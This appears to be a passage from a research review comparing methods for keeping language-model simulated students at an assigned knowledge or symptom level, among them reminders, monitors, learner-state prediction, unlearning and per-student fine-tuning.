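Leins and colleagues tested this with the student with ADHD whose symptom rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. That drop occurred in the control condition of their experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student 25 times in each combination of six conditions and two symptom strengths, for a total of 1,200 conversations. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest turns on 18 symptoms without seeing the student's instructions.

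In two conditions, a program sent the student a message after turns 8, 16 and 24. The message either repeated the full persona or reminded the student, in two sentences, to follow the system prompt. Two further conditions used the same messages but sent them only when the latest rating differed from the rating at turn 4 by at least about 4.3 points. The last condition used the same trigger and added a monitor, another copy of DeepSeek. The monitor read the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at turn 4. It then wrote two to four sentences on which behaviours the student should increase or reduce. Every message stayed in the context for one reply, and the friend in the conversation never saw it.

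| Message to the student | Rating at turn 4 | Rating at turn 28 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder, at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Monitor's instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

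The percentages leave out the first eight turns, when no message could have had an effect and the rating fell fastest. Over the whole conversation, the monitored student lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 points the control student lost.

Waiting for drift before sending a message gave no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more messages, because the rating crossed the threshold so often. The typical conversation received four repetitions of the persona or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues also point out that such a trigger can respond only to drift that has already happened.

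The effect of each message wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points between two checkpoints if the program had repeated the persona between them, and fell by 5.2 points if it hadn't. The second figure includes the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern is consistent with a system prompt losing influence with distance. Distance can't fully explain the drift, though, because in separate runs, repeating the persona five times instead of three raised the final rating only from 13.2 to 13.6.

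The monitor may have done better because it turned a general description into advice for the current exchange. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that it also had an unfair advantage, because it worked from the same 18 items that the raters scored, so its advice could match exactly what they would look for. No human raters checked whether the monitored student seemed more like someone with ADHD. The target was the student's own behaviour at turn 4, so a student who started out unconvincing would have stayed that way.

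### From symptoms to knowledge

The student with ADHD drifted by becoming less restless and distracted, and a message could correct this by asking for more of that behavior. A tutee usually drifts by showing knowledge it shouldn't have, and it is hard to write a message against that without making the problem worse. For example, an instruction not to reveal that "low" moves to the position after the middle puts that rule into the context. If the tutee is supposed to have a misconception, the monitor could restate the false belief instead, but a plain gap in knowledge has no belief to restate.

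When a simulated student reveals too much knowledge, the lapse is also harder to undo than a lapse in temperament. A student who seems calm at turn 12 can be fidgety again at turn 16, and nobody will find it odd. But once AlgoBo has explained the pointers, the tutor has read the explanation, so a monitor that examines finished replies catches the lapse too late to prevent it.

The biggest difference is that the symptoms should stay the same for all 28 turns, while a tutee's knowledge should grow as the tutor teaches. A monitor that held AlgoBo to its behaviour at turn 4 would correct it for using what it had learned since. To avoid that, the monitor would need an up-to-date record of what AlgoBo has learned, which the knowledge state provides. A monitor therefore makes more sense as an addition to the Reflect-Respond pipeline than as a substitute.

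A specific correction probably also works better than a general reminder for keeping a simulated learner at its assigned knowledge level. The two-sentence reminder did not significantly slow the decline for the student with milder symptoms, and a knowledge level tends to consist of similarly fine distinctions. The 87% figure is not an estimate of how much leakage a monitor would prevent.

### Predicting a learner instead of playing one

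All of these messages leave the model playing a role. HACHIMI-II, the system built by Jiang and colleagues, has the model predict in the third person what a particular learner will do next. In words, its equations are:

```text
student model = model's summary of (past record, conversation so far)
learner state = model's prediction from (student model, current question
                or tutor's message, conversation so far)
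constraints   = fixed rules applied to the learner state
reply         = model's text, given all of the above
```

The student model describes the learner's ability and habits. It combines the learner's actual record with the best match from a collection of a million generated personas, which fills in background such as motivation. The learner state forecasts, for one question or message, what the learner can reach, which error they will probably make, how confident they will be, and whether they will try the step or ask for help. In a conversation, it also labels any misconception as inactive, active, weakening or resolved.

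Ordinary code then turns the state into constraints, so the same state always produces the same constraints. For example, if the state predicts that the learner won't explain anything, the reply is limited to one sentence and can't include a full derivation. Finally, the system checks the reply against the constraints and rewrites it if the reply breaks any of them.

One example question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and comes back at 15. The walk takes 30 minutes out and 20 minutes back, so the average speed is 600 ÷ 50 = 12 metres a minute. The pupil being simulated had answered 80% of 30 earlier questions correctly, but only 43% of the word problems among them. HACHIMI-II predicted that this pupil would find the two times but then average the two speeds, and it answered 12.5. Three versions of the same model that were playing a student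 all gave the correct answer, 12. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the data record only whether an answer was correct, so nobody knows whether the pupil averaged the speeds or did something else.

#### The spread of ability

Jiang and colleagues compared simulated and real students on three sets of questions: third-grade maths in Chinese (XES3G5M), maths questions from Eedi, and the science section of ENEM, Brazil's secondary-school exam. All the methods ran on Qwen3.5-397B. To compare whole groups, they ranked the real and simulated students separately by accuracy, then averaged the gap in accuracy between students of equal rank. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance, given here in percentage points.

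| Questions | Real students' mean accuracy | HACHIMI-II's mean accuracy | Gap, best role prompt | Gap, HACHIMI-II | Gap, HACHIMI-II without the learner state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XES3G5M | 83.1% | 82.8% | 32.7 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Eedi | 57.4% | 59.3% | 11.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| ENEM | 39.4% | 38.4% | 40.9 | 16.9 | 40.9 |

The role prompts produced much the same student every time. On ENEM, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of the questions correctly, while the role-prompted versions of those students answered 78% to 83%. HACHIMI-II distinguished weak students from strong ones but exaggerated the gap. Its versions of the weakest third answered 15% correctly, and its versions of the strongest third answered 68%, compared with 61% for the real students.

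Jiang and colleagues throughout call the failure of role prompts "competence leakage". The term fits the ENEM results well, but on XES3G5M the role-prompted pupils had the opposite fault. They scored about 50%, while the real pupils scored 83%.

Reproducing a class's overall results is also easier than predicting which questions an individual pupil will get right. HACHIMI-II's answers matched the real student's, right or wrong, in 75.2% of cases on XES3G5M, 60.6% on Eedi and 63.0% on ENEM. Always answering correctly would have matched in 83.1% of cases on XES3G5M and 57.4% on Eedi, and always answering wrongly would have matched in 60.6% on ENEM. HACHIMI-II therefore did worse than a constant answer on XES3G5M and only two or three percentage points better on the other two sets. It was much better at ranking students by ability, with rank correlations of about 0.7 on all three sets.

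#### Errors in conversation

The dialogue tests used real maths tutoring conversations, with 17,256 student messages to human tutors on Eedi and 917 to Khan Academy's language-model tutor. At each point, a method received the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. GPT-5.4 then labelled the errors in the real and simulated messages. A simulated error counted as matching a real one only if both involved the same type of knowledge, occurred at the same stage of the solution and had the same kind of cause.

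One of the comparison methods gave the role-playing model a profile of the learner and a short-term memory of the conversation.

| Method | Real errors matched, Eedi | Real errors matched, Khan Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role prompt | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Role prompt with limits on knowledge | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Role prompt with learner profile | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Role prompt with profile and memory | 16.2% | 10.5% |
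| HACHIMI-II | 31.5% | 56.5% |
| HACHIMI-II without the learner state | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| HACHIMI-II with the state but no fixed constraints | 30.7% | 56.3% |

The memory made no useful difference. This is weak evidence against AlgoBo, because the two designs share little except the word "memory". The comparison method remembered what people had said, but it did not keep a record of what the learner knew or restrict replies to that record.

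The Khan Academy figure overstates HACHIMI-II's performance. Its simulated students made about 2.3 times as many errors as the real ones, and a simulator that errs so often is bound to match more real errors. Only a third of its errors came at a point where the real student also made one. The result on the Eedi conversations is more convincing, because HACHIMI-II made slightly fewer errors than the real students and 61% of its errors came at points where the real student also made one. In one of these conversations, a pupil asked to multiply out 3(n − 4) wrote 3n − 4. HACHIMI-II predicted this mistake and reproduced it, while the four role-playing methods all gave the correct answer, 3n − 12.

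Removing the learner state undid almost all of this. On ENEM, the simulated students' mean accuracy rose from 38.4% to 80.2%, about the same as with the role prompts. This version also lost most of its constraints, because the code derives them from the state. When only the fixed constraints were removed (the table's last row), the share of matched errors hardly changed, so in conversation most of the benefit seems to come from writing down the expected error before the reply. The constraints mattered more on ENEM, where removing them widened the gap from 16.9 to 25.7 points.

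AlgoBo's record and HACHIMI-II's state are both explicit, but AlgoBo revises one record throughout a lesson, while HACHIMI-II makes a new forecast at every turn. A bad forecast therefore needn't do lasting damage. But nothing forces two forecasts to agree, so a pupil could hold a misconception at turn 6, lose it at turn 7 and have it back at turn 8. In the experiments, the model always continued from the real pupil's messages and never from its own, so they couldn't reveal this inconsistency or test for drift. HACHIMI-II also needs a learner's earlier answers, which a designer who makes up a first-year programmer doesn't have.

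### Settling the mistake before writing the reply

*EducaSim*, the simulated programming class, decides whether a student should fail before it writes the reply. Its designers cut lecture transcripts into pieces and label each with a low, medium or high level of engagement and a note on what the student does and doesn't know. When an agent is about to speak, the program retrieves the memories that score highest for recency, importance and similarity to the current conversation. In a first call, the model judges whether the student could reasonably answer. In a second, it chooses the kind of answer, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misreading if the student couldn't, and a short, vague or well-formed answer if the student could. In a third, it writes the answer.

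Someone who has already decided that the student will guess has less reason to work out the right answer, and the same may be true of the model. But GPT-4.1-mini still makes the first judgement, and it can write introductory Python but has to estimate what a half-attentive student would remember. The label passed to the last call, such as "careless", has no mathematical or programming content. It doesn't specify which mistake to make, so the student may make a different one next time. The designers did not measure leakage. They report 254 sessions with a median length of 11 minutes, at a cost of 5 to 10 US cents each, so three calls per reply are at least affordable.

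Code can decide more strictly than a model whether the student answers correctly. With ordinary prompts, the five student profiles tested by An and colleagues scored near perfect. Even a stripped-down version of their method, which only drew at random whether the student answers correctly, spread the profiles' scores over a range of 30 to 55 percentage points.

HypoCompass goes furthest in this direction by preparing the mistakes before the lesson starts. Ma, Shen and colleagues describe it in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* as a system for practising debugging. The learner acts as a teaching assistant with a queue of simulated students, each with a faulty program. The learner writes tests to expose the fault and picks an explanation from a list. The simulated student corrects the code if the explanation is right, and otherwise points out that it doesn't fit the program's behaviour.

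A language model writes the faulty programs, explanations and corrections in advance, and a person checks them. For each problem, the model produces more programs than the lesson needs, and the system discards those that work and keeps a varied selection of the rest. Even here, the model showed more competence than intended. When the researchers asked it to correct one fault, it often corrected others as well. They then asked it to translate a described change into an old and a new snippet of code, which reduced these overcorrections by 70%. AlgoBo's Compose step uses the same technique.

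In a one-hour study, 19 novices improved their debugging scores by 11.7% and finished 13.6% faster after using HypoCompass. The study had no control group, and one of the practice problems also appeared in the first test, so practice alone could account for some of the gain. HypoCompass controls its tutee so tightly that learners can't teach it freely. They choose from prepared explanations and never have to put one into words, which is the part of teaching that knowledge-building depends on.

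### Removing knowledge from the weights

Song and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from a model so that it wouldn't have to pretend ignorance when playing a tutee. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 Python topics. They chose the 16 topics with the most questions for removal and trained the model on up to half of the questions on those topics. For each question, they replaced the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and moved the model's probabilities towards those. They used another 441 questions, mostly on the other topics, to protect the rest of its knowledge.

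"Unlearning" is a slightly misleading name, because the training pushes the model towards wrong answers as well as away from right ones. That may suit a tutee, which needs wrong beliefs that can be corrected. But the designer doesn't choose those beliefs individually, and so can't easily use the method to create a student who swaps the two pointer updates but is otherwise correct.

*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) describes the main difficulty in unlearning research as the trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping everything else. Song and colleagues give test results only for the 16 topics they meant to damage, so their results don't show whether the model could still do what a beginner should be able to do. The experiments on training models to hold misconceptions, described earlier, suggest that damage spreads.

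Teaching such a tutee means training it again. In the experiment, when the tutee got a question wrong, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as the teacher, explained the point. The researchers then trained the tutee on the conversation and gave it the same question again. One tutee first answered that Python's `raise ... from` hides the original error for security. After retraining, it correctly answered that the command links the two errors to help with debugging. A correct second answer could come from memory rather than understanding, but the retrained models also regained part of their lost accuracy on test questions.

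DeepSeek also polished the tutee's grammar and tone before anyone read the reply, so a model with full knowledge of Python produced the novice's final wording. The researchers told it to preserve the meaning, but knowledge could leak at this kind of step, as it could in AlgoBo.

Song and colleagues report in their abstract that the altered model gives more novice-like replies than prompting does. Their experiments, however, compare it with the original model, and they list a comparison with prompt-based methods as future work. No human tutor has taught one of these tutees. The argument for the method is that a model can't reveal knowledge it no longer has, but this advantage has not yet been measured.

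### Training on real learners

Scarlatos and colleagues, who trained models on real tutoring conversations, noticed that the simulated students all tended to respond similarly, although the real ones ranged from terse to talkative. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, address this by training one model per student. One student's records are too few to train on alone, so they first train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records from many students and then train it further on that student's records. They built 60 simulators, for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students.

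They measured fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces the student's own response, such as the move a player actually made. Responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct response after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
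| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The chess result is impressive for such a small model. In one position, three players made three different moves, and their simulators predicted all three. In maths, the fidelity advantage over a prompted GPT-5.4 is under three points.

High responsiveness to guidance may not be desirable in a simulated student. Yang and colleagues count every correction after guidance as a success and include no irrelevant guidance for comparison. A model that corrected itself after almost any comment, like most of those tested by Do and colleagues, could therefore score very well. The training also encourages this fault. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the tutor's guidance, and every training example ends with the chess engine's best move or the answer in the key. The records of real students include their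 mistakes but not how they responded to a tutor.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk. A player had pushed a pawn and missed a strong queen check. The tutor asked leading questions without naming the square, and the simulator of that player found the engine's best move. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as skill in following guidance. But if the player who made the blunder would not have found the move from the same questions, the simulator's reply contains competence leakage.

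This may matter less for training a tutor. Yang and colleagues used the simulator trained on many players to reward a chess tutor for helpful guidance, and experienced players judged 90.5% of that tutor's replies free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% when a prompted GPT-5.4 played the student. But the first tutor's reward also included a separate check on whether it described the board correctly, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulated student alone.

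Do and colleagues reward the selectivity that StudentSim lacks. Besides training models on sample replies, they tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and receives a score for each. A correction earns +1 after relevant feedback and −0.5 after irrelevant or generic feedback, and failing to correct earns the opposite. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

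⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G) = ⅔ · SFS,

where the symbols are those of the selective flip score (SFS) introduced earlier. The model can therefore raise its reward only by becoming more selective. Sample replies still produced the largest single gains. Combining this kind of reward with records of individual learners looks feasible, but Yang and colleagues left longer learning for later and tested only one response to one piece of guidance.

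*Who Am I?* (2026) combines training with a written record. Its trained simulator works from a profile of the student, with some sections on knowledge and misconceptions and others on conversational behaviour. Removing the knowledge sections most reduced how well the simulator matched the student's correct and incorrect answers. Removing the behaviour sections also made it worse at reproducing errors, even though the knowledge sections remained. Conversational behaviour apparently helps predict what students will get wrong, but AlgoBo's two lists of facts and code don't record how students talk.

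### How the approaches compare

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares Reflect-Respond with any of these alternatives. The percentages above can't be used to compare the methods because they measure different things: symptom ratings, matched errors, test accuracy and corrections after guidance.

Ambati and colleagues provide the closest thing to indirect evidence. Their simulated student, like AlgoBo, answers from a stored record. They compared ways of tutoring this student but did not compare it with other simulators. On one set of maths word problems, the student solved 4.3% at the first attempt. This rose to only 8.4% after up to five hints and 7.3% after up to five requests to explain its reasoning, but to 66.4% with worked examples. By contrast, most of the prompted students in Do and colleagues' experiment corrected themselves after a single comment that the answer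 was wrong.

This suggests that a stored state helps a tutee stay at its assigned knowledge level when feedback doesn't teach it anything. The two experiments used different models and problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The stored-state student may also improve too little, since a real student would probably learn more from five hints. Its score changed more on a set of multiple-choice science questions, rising from 14.4% to 41.7% with hints. Five attempts at a multiple-choice question give it several chances to guess correctly, and the options may have prompted the model's own knowledge, as they probably did in AlgoBo's quiz.

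| Approach | What it stores | When it updates | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated persona or reminder | The original prompt | Never; a program sends it again | Only the prompt | The effect wears off within a few turns, and the prompt ignores what the tutee has learned |
| Monitor | A target for each behaviour | The target stays fixed; the monitor writes a new instruction after drift | A way to score the behaviour, and extra calls to a model | It reacts after the faulty reply and may serve the scoring scale more than the role |
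| Reflect-Respond | An editable list of facts and code | After each message, before the reply | Worked examples for four calls, and a starting record | The reply can go beyond the record, and errors in the record persist |
| HACHIMI-II | The learner's past answers and a description of the learner | A new forecast at every turn | Records of the learner it simulates | Forecasts may contradict each other, and it can make errors where the learner would not |
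| *EducaSim* | Course material, with a level of engagement for each piece | New memories during the session; no stated rule for raising the levels | Course transcripts | The model misjudges what the student could know, and errors have no fixed content |
| HypoCompass | Faulty programs, explanations and corrections | When the learner picks the right explanation | A reference solution, tests and a person to check the material | The tutee can't respond to an explanation that nobody prepared |
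| Unlearning | Altered weights | Through further training | A model with open weights, and questions on each topic | Teaching is slow, and other knowledge may suffer |
| StudentSim | Weights trained for one student | The weights stay fixed; guidance acts through the context | Records of many learners and of the one it simulates | It may accept guidance too readily, and nobody has tested it over a whole lesson |
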